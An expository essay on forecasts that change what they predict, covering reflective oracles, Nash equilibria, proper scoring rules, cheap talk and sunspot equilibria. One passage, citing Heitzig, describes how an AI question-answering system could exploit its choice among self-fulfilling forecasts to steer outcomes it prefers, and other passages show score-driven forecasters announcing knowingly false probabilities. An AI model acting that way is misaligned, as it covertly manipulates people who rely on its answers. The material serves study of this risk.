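In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of a fixed kind for programs while they run. Here each question names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. For simplicity, suppose that it always stops and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow three rules:

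- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is always "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be either, with any odds.

"Yes" therefore means that the probability is at least p, and "no" means that it is at most p.

### A program that contradicts the oracle

Suppose a program receives a yes-or-no answer to whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite, outputting 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no".

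Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below one half, the program is more likely than not to output 1, so the rules require "yes" every time, which would make x equal 1. If x is above one half, the rules require "no" every time, which would make x equal 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that every reflective oracle must answer this question by flipping a fair coin.

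Over 100 runs, the oracle answers "yes" about 50 times and the program outputs 1 about 50 times. Suppose the oracle instead used the same coin to choose between two definite forecasts, "it will output 1" and "it will output 0", and the program again did the opposite. The outputs would be the same, but every forecast would be false, as with the radio station's coin. The reflective oracle's answers are all true because they are about the program's chance of outputting 1, which is 50 percent.

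The probability that the oracle answers "yes" can differ from the threshold. If the program asks about a threshold of 70 percent instead of 50, the only consistent solution is that the program outputs 1 on 70 percent of runs, so the oracle answers "yes" on 30 percent of them.

The answers describe the program's chance before it consults the oracle. Once it receives "yes", it is certain to output 0. An onlooker who asks the oracle the same question gets a separate coin toss. She learns nothing from it about the program's toss, so for her the chance is still 50 percent. If she overheard the answer the program received, she could predict its output every time.

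### How the coin removes the jump

Publishing a probability fails when people's reaction to it changes abruptly at the wrong point. The contradicting program reacts just as abruptly, but to a random draw instead of the probability itself, so its chance of outputting 1 changes gradually with the oracle's odds.

For a single question, this is enough to prove that consistent odds exist. Suppose a program consults the oracle a limited number of times, always with the same question about itself and a threshold p. Let P(x) be its chance of outputting 1 when the oracle answers "yes" with probability x. P is a polynomial in x, so it is continuous, and there are three cases:

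- If P(0) ≤ p, the oracle can always answer "no".
- If P(1) ≥ p, it can always answer "yes".
- Otherwise P(0) is above p and P(1) is below it, so P(x) = p for some x in between. At that point the rules permit any odds, including x.

Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to cover all programs and thresholds at once. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of permitted values instead of a single value. At the threshold, the rule permits every probability from 0 to 1, which fills the gap where a single-valued rule would jump.

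The same idea would help the town with the free buses, where the chance of a jam is 80 percent without buses and 30 percent with them. Suppose officials drew lots when the published chance was exactly 50 percent, and ran the buses with probability 0.6 instead of always running them. The chance of a jam would then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the station could correctly publish 50 percent. The number would be right for anyone who had not yet seen whether the buses were running.

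### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose each player can predict the other. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first would rather choose tails too. For any pair of definite choices, one player would rather switch.

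Game theorists resolve the problem with *mixed strategies*, which are lotteries over moves. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2.

The players can publish these probabilities without harm. If the first announces that she will toss a fair coin, the second wins half the time whatever he does. If he also announces a fair coin toss, she can't gain by changing her plan either. With any other published odds, at least one player would have a reason to change plans. For example, if she announces that she will choose heads with probability 60 percent, he can choose tails every time and win 60 percent of the rounds. She would then do better to choose tails herself.

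But if she tosses her fair coin and announces "heads" before he chooses, he chooses tails. She loses whenever she keeps to the announcement, and if she doesn't keep to it, the announcement is false. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to a test by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, under which an action must still look best to someone who has learned that she will take it. Choosing heads fails the test when the opponent can predict it, while tossing the coin passes.

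However, a player whose opponent tosses a fair coin has no reason to toss one herself, even though she has no reason to do anything else, since she would win just as much by always playing heads. A reflective oracle provides the randomness through its answers.

### Oracles and Nash equilibria

Fallenstein and colleagues define a player as a program that asks the oracle which of its two actions is better. Let u(1) and u(0) be the player's expected payoffs from the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper program outputs 1 with probability

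½ + ½[u(1) − u(0)].

The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. The player takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, but the two actions are then equally good.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. If the second player chooses heads with probability s, the first player's payoffs are s for heads and 1 − s for tails, so her helper outputs 1 with probability s. In effect, she asks whether he is more likely than not to choose heads so that she can copy him, and he asks the same about her so that he can do the opposite. Together they do what the contradicting program does alone, and the oracle must answer both questions with a fair coin.

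The odds aren't always even. Suppose the first player wins three dollars for matching on heads and one dollar for matching on tails. If the second player chooses heads with probability s, she is indifferent between heads and tails when 3s = 1 − s, so s must be 1/4. She still chooses heads half the time, because her odds have to keep him indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed.

The general theorem covers any number of players with two actions each. The oracle follows the rules on the players' questions if and only if the probabilities of its answers form a Nash equilibrium. Players with more than two actions can compare them two at a time.

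For every Nash equilibrium there is also a reflective oracle that produces it, so the rules don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. For example, a program might ask an oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can consistently answer "yes" always, never, or half the time. The bank's newspaper had a similar choice among three correct probabilities.

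Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. For a finite list of questions about programs that ask the oracle only questions on the list, and at most a fixed number of times, they construct a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent odds for every answer. Each question has a player whose probability of choosing "yes" becomes the oracle's probability of answering "yes". Because a program may ask the same question more than once, further players act as copies of that player and ensure that the copies match it. The game for the contradicting program has three players.

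### The costs

The copies are necessary because each query needs its own coin toss, even when the question is the same. Suppose a program queries the oracle twice about whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x and uses a separate toss for each query, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². This must equal 1/2, so x is about 29 percent. If one toss served for both queries, x would be 50 percent.

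Separate tosses also keep players from exploiting each other. In matching pennies, the second player could ask the oracle the same question as the first player, but his answer would agree with hers only half the time. If the oracle always gave them the same answer, he would win every round.

A radio broadcast can't meet this condition, because every driver hears the same draw. Suppose drivers stay home when the station announces that the chance of a jam is at least 50 percent, and drive when it announces that the chance is at most 50 percent. If the station chooses between the announcements by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a jam before the toss is 50 percent, so both announcements are true of that chance. But the bridge never jams after the "at least" announcement and always jams after the "at most" one, so a listener who plans her trip by the announcement is misled every morning.

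The other drawback is that no computer can calculate all of a reflective oracle's odds. Leike and colleagues show why. If a computer could do it, a program could calculate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0. The program could then output 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. It doesn't toss coins or consult the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer must be certain too. An estimate within a third is enough to distinguish a certain "yes" from a certain "no", so the program would always make the oracle's answer wrong. The program reacts to the odds themselves, as drivers react to a published probability, and its output jumps from 1 to 0 when the calculated probability passes one half.

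Leike and colleagues also prove that at least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, meaning that a computer can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to the oracle's odds, but nobody can tell how close the latest one is. At stage k, an approximation covers the first k questions on a list of all possible questions, with odds in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The computer can check it by running each program for k steps and seeing whether the answers already break the rules.

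These limits apply to an oracle that answers questions about all programs. For a short list of questions, such as those in matching pennies, any method that finds a Nash equilibrium gives the probability of each answer.

### Uses of reflective oracles

Most recent work with reflective oracles concerns idealized learners such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and favors simple ones. AIXI is not computable, so it can't represent an environment that contains another AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the agent and its environment can be equally powerful. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this an excellent approach, partly because the oracle is computable in the limit, but they see the approach's reliance on unlimited computing power as a serious limitation.

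A second line of work is about how players could learn to play a Nash equilibrium. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will come close to one if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle include their own best replies, so players who consider all of them can satisfy the condition. But the players have to share one oracle, which already gives them a common solution to their circular beliefs about each other.

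The connection to Nash equilibrium also depends on how the players choose. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that players evaluate each action by what it causes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat each action as evidence about similar agents. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, suggests picking a specially "cooperative" oracle for games between copies, but doesn't develop the idea.

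Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, which answers questions about one predictor's forecasts instead of the output of any program. A reflective oracle has to assign a program that never stops some chance of outputting 1, which can be arbitrary. The alternative avoids this but limits how often programs may consult the oracle, so agents that use it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

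*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) comes closest to public forecasting. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by weighing all the programs that might have produced it, giving more weight to shorter ones. If someone chooses every other digit based on its forecasts, and each remaining digit repeats the one before, the ordinary version can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind, even when the rule covers only some of the digits.

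The same predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including those that react to its forecasts, in a sense that pools nearby forecasts with computable weights. If the next digit is 1 whenever the predictor announces a probability of a 1 below 50 percent, and 0 otherwise, all but finitely many of its forecasts must lie within one percentage point of 50. Otherwise it would keep announcing probabilities below 49 percent that were always followed by a 1, or above 51 percent that were always followed by a 0, and its errors would not average out. The predictor uses the random answers only to calculate the definite probability it announces each time. A forecaster who wants only calibration doesn't need an oracle, since Foster and Hart's procedure achieves a similar guarantee without one.

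## Whether a forecaster scored on accuracy would use either remedy

So far we have assumed that the forecaster will use whichever remedy works. If her pay depends on accuracy, she may do better with neither. Under the usual measures of accuracy, she gains nothing by drawing forecasts at random, and she often scores better by publishing a probability that she knows to be wrong.

### Proper scoring rules

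A *scoring rule* gives the forecaster a penalty that depends on the probability p she announced and on what happened. The best-known rule is the squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she announces 70 percent, her penalty is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A rule is *proper* if announcing the probability she believes minimizes her expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a higher expected penalty.

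Suppose the event has chance q whatever she announces. Her expected squared error is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far her forecast p is from the true chance q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 0.25 at even odds. She can't change q, so she minimizes her expected error only by announcing q, which makes squared error strictly proper.

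If people react to her forecast, the chance is g(p) instead of q, and her expected squared error is

L(p) = (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

When a forecast can change the outcome, a forecaster can lower her penalty by making the event more predictable as well as by estimating its probability accurately. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, attribute the failure of ordinary scoring rules to this extra incentive.

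### Why a lottery earns nothing

Suppose she draws p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ with probabilities λ₁, λ₂, ..., λₙ, and people react to the number she draws. Whenever she draws pᵢ, her expected penalty is L(pᵢ), just as if she had chosen that number deliberately. The lottery's expected penalty is therefore

λ₁L(p₁) + λ₂L(p₂) + ... + λₙL(pₙ).

This is an average, so it can't be lower than the smallest L(pᵢ). She does at least as well as the lottery by announcing that pᵢ every time. The proof works for every reaction, with or without jumps, and for every rule that scores forecasts one at a time. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) makes the same argument for events that don't react to forecasts.

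In the town with the free buses, announcing 50 percent every morning has an expected squared error of 0.25, and no other number does better. The lottery over 49 and 50 percent that matches on average has an only slightly higher error of 0.252, but the bridge jams on about 50 percent of mornings under the lottery, compared with 30 percent if the station always announces 50.

If an employer wants the lottery, she must therefore require it or judge the whole record instead of averaging scores. She could use the hindsight standard of Farina and Perdomo, which compares the forecaster's error with that of the best constant forecast for the same outcomes. If the station always announces 50 percent, its error is 0.04 higher than the 0.21 that a constant forecast of 30 percent would have had. If it always announces 49, the excess is 0.096. Under the lottery the excess is only about 0.002, because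 no constant forecast does much better on a record with jams on half the mornings. The lottery can have a smaller excess than always announcing either number because the best constant forecast depends on the whole record.

Even this standard doesn't always require a lottery. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo show that the forecaster can replace a stable lottery with a single stable forecast when similar forecasts lead to similar outcomes and the loss is well behaved.

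The averaging proof also works only if people see the draw. If they know only the odds of each draw, changing those odds changes the chance of the event after every draw, so there is no fixed L(pᵢ) to average. For example, V'yugin's opponent prevents the event only if a draw above 50 percent is more likely than not. If the forecaster publishes a single number, her squared error is at least 0.25. If she instead flips a fair coin to choose between 50 and 100 percent, the opponent makes the event happen every time. Her squared error is then 0.25 when she draws 50 percent and zero when she draws 100 percent, for an average of 0.125.

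### The calibrated forecast and the accurate one

Perdomo uses his example of one-point errors to argue that calibration isn't enough. The forecaster who mixes 50 percent with a number just above it can pass any given continuous test, but her squared error is about 0.25. If she always announced 0 percent, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and her error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100 percent would give her the same error.

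| Forecast | Frequency of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or just above, by fair coin | 50 percent | 0.25 |
| Always 0 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 |
| Always 100 percent | 99 percent | 0.01 |
| 0 or 100 percent, by fair coin | 50 percent | 0.01 |

Every announcement in this example is wrong by one percentage point, so (p − g(p))² is always 0.0001. The rest of the penalty comes from the event's unpredictability. The forecaster who announces 0 percent gets a lower penalty than the one who announces 50 percent because her forecast makes the event rare, not because she is better at judging chances.

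Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should actively steer outcomes. However, squared error is a poor guide to which outcomes to steer toward. Suppose a forecast of 0 percent leads 1 percent of students to drop out of school, and a forecast of 100 percent leads 99 percent to drop out. Both forecasts have the same squared error, but the students and the school would much prefer the forecast of 0 percent. Perdomo notes that a loss function can include a preference for particular outcomes, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as good.

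Calibration and accuracy also conflict less here than they appear to. A fair coin toss between 0 and 100 percent (the last row of the table) matches the outcome exactly on average and has the lowest possible error. No test with weights between −1 and 1 shows an average error above 0.01, so anyone who can tolerate an error of one percentage point can have both calibration and accuracy. A planner who must prepare for each case separately would prefer this lottery to Perdomo's, because after hearing the draw she knows almost for certain what will happen.

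When the chance of a jam falls from 1 to 0 as the announcement passes 50 percent, the forecaster gets the lowest squared error by announcing 50 percent every morning. The bridge then jams every morning. She knows that a jam is certain, but raising her number would prevent it and lowering it would increase her error. A lottery over 50 and 51 percent would be better for drivers because it leaves the bridge clear on about half the mornings, but its squared error is slightly higher, about 0.255 instead of 0.25.

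### When the best-scoring probability is false

A self-consistent probability may not have the best score either. In the town where g(p) = 1 − p², the station is correct if it publishes 61.8 percent, and its expected squared error is 0.236. If it publishes 57.7 percent, the chance of a jam rises to 66.7 percent. The forecast is then off by 9 points, but the expected error falls to 0.230, the lowest possible, because the outcome is more predictable.

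This happens because, near a self-consistent number, (p − g(p))² grows only with the square of the forecaster's departure from that number, while the event's unpredictability usually changes in proportion to the departure. A small move in the right direction therefore lowers the penalty, unless the reaction is flat at that point or the self-consistent probability is exactly 50 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no choice of strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction for which p* is the only self-consistent answer but some other announcement scores better. The reaction is

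g(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*,

where α is small, so people make the forecast nearly true but drift slightly toward p*. If α were zero, every number would be self-consistent, and at least one would score better than p* because strictly proper rules favor some more predictable events. A small enough α barely changes the scores, so that number still wins. With squared error, p* = 0.5 and α = 0.1, an announcement of 100 percent leads to a chance of 95 percent. Its expected error is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the correct announcement of 50.

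Their example of the newspaper and the bank shows how harmful this can be. The newspaper's three correct announcements, 10, 60 and 90 percent, have expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But under the formula for the readers' reaction, announcing 100 percent has a lower expected error, 0.054. A newspaper that aimed only to minimize squared error would announce that a run was certain, and there would be a run on about 95 percent of days.

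Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error of the best-scoring forecast when a one-point change in the announcement moves the actual chance by at most K points. Under squared error, the best-scoring announcement differs from the resulting chance by at most K/2. If K is below 1, the announcement is also within K/(2(1 − K)) of the only self-consistent number. For K = 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and 16.7 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, they are about 5.6 and 7.5 points.

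Errors of this size can occur even when people react weakly. If the self-consistent probability is 30 percent and K is 0.25 throughout, announcing 20 percent gives the lowest expected squared error, but the actual chance is then 27.5 percent. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the chances it led to. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another would produce a distance of that size.

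### Changing what the score rewards

For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the probability that results from it. The rule does this by penalizing errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If K is 0.25 and the employer will accept an error of one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport near 67 percent is about 65 times the penalty for the same misreport near 50 percent. If K is 1, it is about 17 million times as large. Every rule with such a tight guarantee has penalties this uneven. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for all reactions of a given strength.

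Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only (p − g(p))², so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The employer doesn't know g(p), but she can estimate it if the forecaster announces the same number at least twice and people's reaction stays the same. Suppose the station announces 62 percent on 100 mornings and the bridge jams on 64. The squared gap is 0.0004. Chance alone would produce a gap even if the announcement were correct, so the employer subtracts 0.64 × 0.36/99, or about 0.0023. The result is negative for this record, but the method is right on average. If a self-consistent number exists, the forecaster can expect the best score only by publishing one.

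Another of their suggestions is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. In the town with the free buses, the station could announce an 80 percent chance of a jam without buses and 30 percent with them. Both numbers are correct whatever officials decide. But if the employer scores only the forecast for the response officials choose, using squared error, the station has a reason to lie about the other. Its expected error is lower without buses (0.16) than with them (0.21), so it could announce that buses make no difference to keep officials from running them, and nobody would find out that this was false.

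A forecaster's behavior also depends on how it searches for a better score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, which ignores how each adjustment affects later outcomes, can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. But if engineers then compare several training methods and keep the one with the best total score, they reintroduce the reward for influencing events.

### Choosing among self-consistent answers

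Several answers can meet either remedy's standard, as in the examples of the obedient depositors and the newspaper. A rule that scores only (p − g(p))² gives all three of the newspaper's correct probabilities a perfect score, so it doesn't determine how often the bank has a run.

Ordinary scoring rules give some of these answers better expected scores than others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-consistent probability that lies between two others never has the best score of the three, which rules out 60 percent. Under squared error, 10 and 90 percent have the same expected score. Suppose the newspaper's owner adds a fixed bonus to the score for every day with a run. The rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't change what a forecaster should announce if she can't influence whether a run happens. But this newspaper can influence that, so among its self-consistent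 answers it would now choose 90 percent.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries about this choice in AI systems that only answer questions. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will act on the answer. If the system announced 10, 80 or 90 percent, that number would become correct. The question gives no reason to prefer one of them, so the system's choice partly decides the company's future. A capable system might learn to use such choices to bring about outcomes it favors, such as ones that are easier to predict, while still answering every question correctly. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. This would be the smallest set that consists of exactly the chances that would result if people acted on the whole set or any subset of it, including the empty one.

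A lottery could also take the choice away from the forecaster. If the newspaper drew 10, 60 or 90 percent with equal odds each day, every announcement would be correct and the newspaper could not favor any of the three. But the bank would have a run on about 53 days in 100, compared with 10 if the newspaper always announced 10 percent.

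## What a forecast chosen by lottery tells a rational audience

Most of the drawn forecasts so far work because people react to the draw as they would to a forecaster's considered judgment. But a driver who knows that a coin chose "jam" may see no reason to stay home. The argument that she should ignore the draw has three premises:

1. Everyone knows that a lottery chose the forecast, and knows its odds.
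2. The draw is independent of everything else that affects the event, such as roadworks or the weather.
3. Nobody gains by reacting to the draw in the same way as other people.

Because the forecast is drawn independently of road conditions, it could help a driver predict a jam only if other drivers reacted to it. Suppose they all stayed home after a forecast of "jam". The bridge would then be clear, and she would do better to drive. The others can work this out too, so they wouldn't keep staying home. The draw therefore gives no driver a reason to change her beliefs or plans.

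For example, suppose driving is 20 minutes faster than the train if the bridge is clear and 20 minutes slower if it jams, and the chance of a jam equals the share of drivers who set out. Driving is the better choice if fewer than half set out and the worse choice if more than half do, so traffic settles at half after either announcement and the bridge jams half the time. In the formula for the matching odds, q = b/(1 − a + b), a and b are now the same number r, so q = r. The station matches the distribution of outcomes by drawing "jam" as often as jams occur anyway.

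If the station sets the lottery's odds each morning from what it knows about the roads, a driver can still learn something from odds of 62 percent, but she learns nothing more from the draw. She then reacts to the odds as she would to a published probability. If officials in the town with the free buses did the same, no odds would give a match, just as no published probability was correct there. The lottery guaranteed a match only because officials reacted to the word drawn.

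A forecast chosen by a public coin toss is deliberately uninformative. Economists study uninformative messages in the theory of *cheap talk*, which covers messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative. The listener ignores them, so the speaker gains nothing by making them informative. In some games this is the only equilibrium, for instance when the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is. Drivers would ignore a road authority that always wanted them to stay home, even if it never tossed a coin.

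Vague messages can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a sender knows more than the receiver, in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the chance of a jam on a bridge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the road authority wants drivers to act as if it were ten points higher than it is. The authority can then credibly convey only whether the chance is above or below 30 percent. Drivers assume 15 percent when they hear "low" and 65 when they hear "high". When the chance is exactly 30, the authority would like them to assume 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one message. A driver who hears "high" learns that the chance of a jam is above 30 percent, while she would learn nothing about it from a coin toss.

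### Keeping the lottery secret

If the station doesn't reveal that it chooses its forecast by coin flip, drivers may mistake the forecast for a judgment and react as before. But in the original town every forecast is false, and anyone who keeps a record will soon notice. A forecaster with a 50% chance of being right each time would get ten forecasts in a row wrong only about once in a thousand tries. Drivers would learn to expect clear roads when the station forecasts a jam.

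People do correct for a forecaster's record in this way. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* describes a large online retailer whose forecasting model was not calibrated, so its ordering team had learned to buy more than the model forecast. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team adjusted. A secret lottery therefore works only if the audience doesn't check the forecaster's record.

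Drawing the forecast at random also involves deception. When the announcer reads out "jam" to the obedient drivers, she knows the bridge will stay clear and relies on them to believe her. She is lying, even though a coin chose which false forecast she reads. The forecasts may match the outcomes in distribution, but that does not excuse the lie, because drivers use each forecast to plan a single morning.

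If depositors always act on the forecast, a forecaster who tosses a coin and announces a run knows that there will be one, so she isn't lying about the run. But she misleads depositors about her grounds, because they assume that she saw trouble at the bank before she spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes the idea that genuine communication is open, meaning that the speaker wants the hearer to recognize what she is trying to do. A secret lottery depends on what philosophers call a "sneaky" intention, one that violates this openness.

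The station could also admit to the lottery without giving the odds. Suppose a listener knows that the odds of drawing "jam" equal the chance of a jam, and she thinks that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hearing "jam" raises her estimate of the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, because that draw is more likely when the odds are high. The draw can influence her without deceiving her, but once she works out the odds, it no longer affects her estimate.

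### Drawing only when necessary

A station can disclose its whole policy and still give drivers a reason to act on a randomly chosen forecast, if it chooses at random only on mornings when no definite forecast would come true. Suppose that on 40 mornings in 100, trucks with no other route jam the bridge whatever drivers do. On another 40, the bridge stays clear even if everyone drives. The station forecasts these 80 mornings correctly. On the remaining 20, drivers' reactions would make either forecast false, so the station tosses a fair coin to choose one. Drivers know the policy but can't tell which kind of morning it is.

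The station announces "jam" on about 50 mornings, and the bridge jams on 40 of them. It announces "clear" on the other 50, and the bridge jams on 10. A driver should therefore put the chance of a jam at 80 percent after "jam" and 20 percent after "clear". If she takes the train whenever the chance is at least 50 percent, she has reason to obey both announcements. Every forecast drawn by coin is false, but the bridge jams on 50 mornings in all, as often as the station announces a jam. If drivers could make the forecast false on a share c of mornings, and the rest were evenly divided between jammed and clear, the chance of a jam would be 1 − c after "jam" and c after "clear". Drivers who follow the same 50 percent rule would obey both announcements as long as c was below one half.

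They also have to trust the station to toss the coin. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) identifies commitment as the fundamental difference between cheap talk and *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will say. A station that hadn't committed could announce "jam" on all 20 difficult mornings. Drivers would still obey, because 40 of its 60 jam announcements would be true. The station would be right just as often, 80 times in 100, and the bridge would jam on 40 mornings instead of 50. The station would lose only the match in distribution, which drivers have little reason to care about.

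A forecaster who draws between neighboring probabilities also combines judgment with chance. A traveler who sees a forecast of 80 percent still has reason to unpack an umbrella, because the coin only decides between neighboring numbers. In the town with the free buses, however, officials react only to the difference between 49 and 50 percent, which the coin decides. If they know this, they have no better reason to order buses after one number than after the other. If they treat the two alike, the errors no longer cancel.

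A forecast drawn at random still affects what officials do if they must follow a written rule, even if everyone involved knows that the draw is meaningless. If the rule requires buses to run when the forecast reaches 50 percent, it applies however the station arrived at that number.

### Following the draw because others do

People may also follow a meaningless draw because they expect others to follow it. Suppose a bank has two depositors, each of whom can leave her money in or withdraw it. The first number in each cell is the first depositor's payoff:

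| | Second leaves money in | Second withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First leaves money in | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First withdraws | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the two depositors does best by doing what the other does. If a newspaper tosses a coin in public and announces "run" or "calm", and each depositor expects the other to obey, then each should obey too. Their payoffs average 2 each with a fair coin, though they would each get 3 if they both ignored it and left their money in.

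This is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines this as an arrangement in which a random draw gives each player a suggested action, and no player can gain by departing from it if the others follow theirs. When everyone sees the same draw, the players' actions after each draw must form a Nash equilibrium. A public draw can therefore change behavior only if there is more than one Nash equilibrium. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma there is only one, in which both players defect and get 1 each. They would average 3 each if a public coin toss chose one to cooperate and the other to defect, but the player chosen to cooperate would always gain by defecting.

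Draws can matter even when nobody wants to copy anyone else, so the third premise is too weak. Aumann gives payoffs for the game of chicken that could describe two cars at a one-lane bridge. If both drivers wait, each gets 6. If one goes, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they get nothing. A public draw of "the northbound car goes first" is worth obeying for both drivers, although each does the opposite of the other. (Private suggestions can do better than any public draw.)

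The argument for ignoring the draw needs a stronger premise, that the event has only one stable probability once the draw is public. The drivers in the large town meet this condition. They could agree that those with odd-numbered license plates travel after a forecast of "jam" and those with even-numbered plates after "clear", but half of them would still set out each morning, so the chance of a jam would be the same after either forecast.

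In economics, a *sunspot* is a random event that people coordinate on even though it has no effect on tastes, resources or technology. The name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain business cycles by actual sunspots. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) shows that sunspots can't affect who consumes what if everyone agrees on their odds and can trade in every market. The supply of goods is the same whether or not the sunspot occurs, so letting consumption depend on it only adds risk, and people who dislike risk would insure against it. If people disagree about the odds, sunspots will matter because people will bet on them. Even when everyone agrees on the odds, sunspots can matter if some people are born too late to buy the insurance.

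Shell applies the idea to bank runs in *Sunspot Equilibrium* (2007). People would never deposit their money if they knew a run was coming, so a run can't be certain, but one that depends on a sunspot can happen if it is unlikely enough. Suppose the two depositors could get 2.5 elsewhere and would withdraw whenever the newspaper drew "run". A deposit pays 3 after "calm" and 1 after "run", so they will use the bank only if the probability of "run" is below 25 percent.

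It is less clear how people would come to follow a sunspot. Branch, McGough and Zhu (2022) note that sunspot equilibria are generally unstable when people learn from experience by reasonable rules instead of starting with rational expectations.

Coordination also does little to justify the radio station's lottery. A crowd that obeys a public draw would also make a definite forecast come true, so the lottery is unnecessary, and the station's contrarian drivers have no reason to coordinate on the draw. In theory, depositors could coordinate in reverse, though it is hard to see how such a custom would start. They would leave their money in after "run" and withdraw it after "calm" because each expected the others to. Forecasts drawn by a fair coin would then have the same distribution as the outcomes, even though everyone knew about the coin.

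### Defying the draw

Someone may defy a forecast out of spite. Suppose one driver takes the train whenever the station forecasts that he will drive, and drives whenever it forecasts that he won't. He knows that a coin chose the forecast, so he learns nothing from it about the bridge, but it still changes his plans because he enjoys making the forecast wrong. For him the draw isn't a sunspot in Cass and Shell's sense, because it affects what he wants.

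A fair coin therefore still gives a match in distribution after the station discloses it. Anyone who knows his habit can also perfectly predict what he will do from the draw, although the coin had no connection with him when it landed.

Disclosing that a forecast was chosen by coin toss may weaken a spiteful person's motive to make it false. If he only resents people who claim to know what he will do, he has no reason to defy a forecaster who tosses a coin in public, because that forecaster makes no such claim. Disclosure makes no difference if he wants every announcement to be false.

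### Does a drawn forecast assert anything?

Many philosophers characterize assertion by a norm. Timothy Williamson's version is that one must assert something only if one knows it, and rival versions require truth, belief or justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assertion that violates the norm is still an assertion. On these accounts, an announcer who says "the bridge will jam" because a secret coin toss came up heads is making an assertion, but an improper one.

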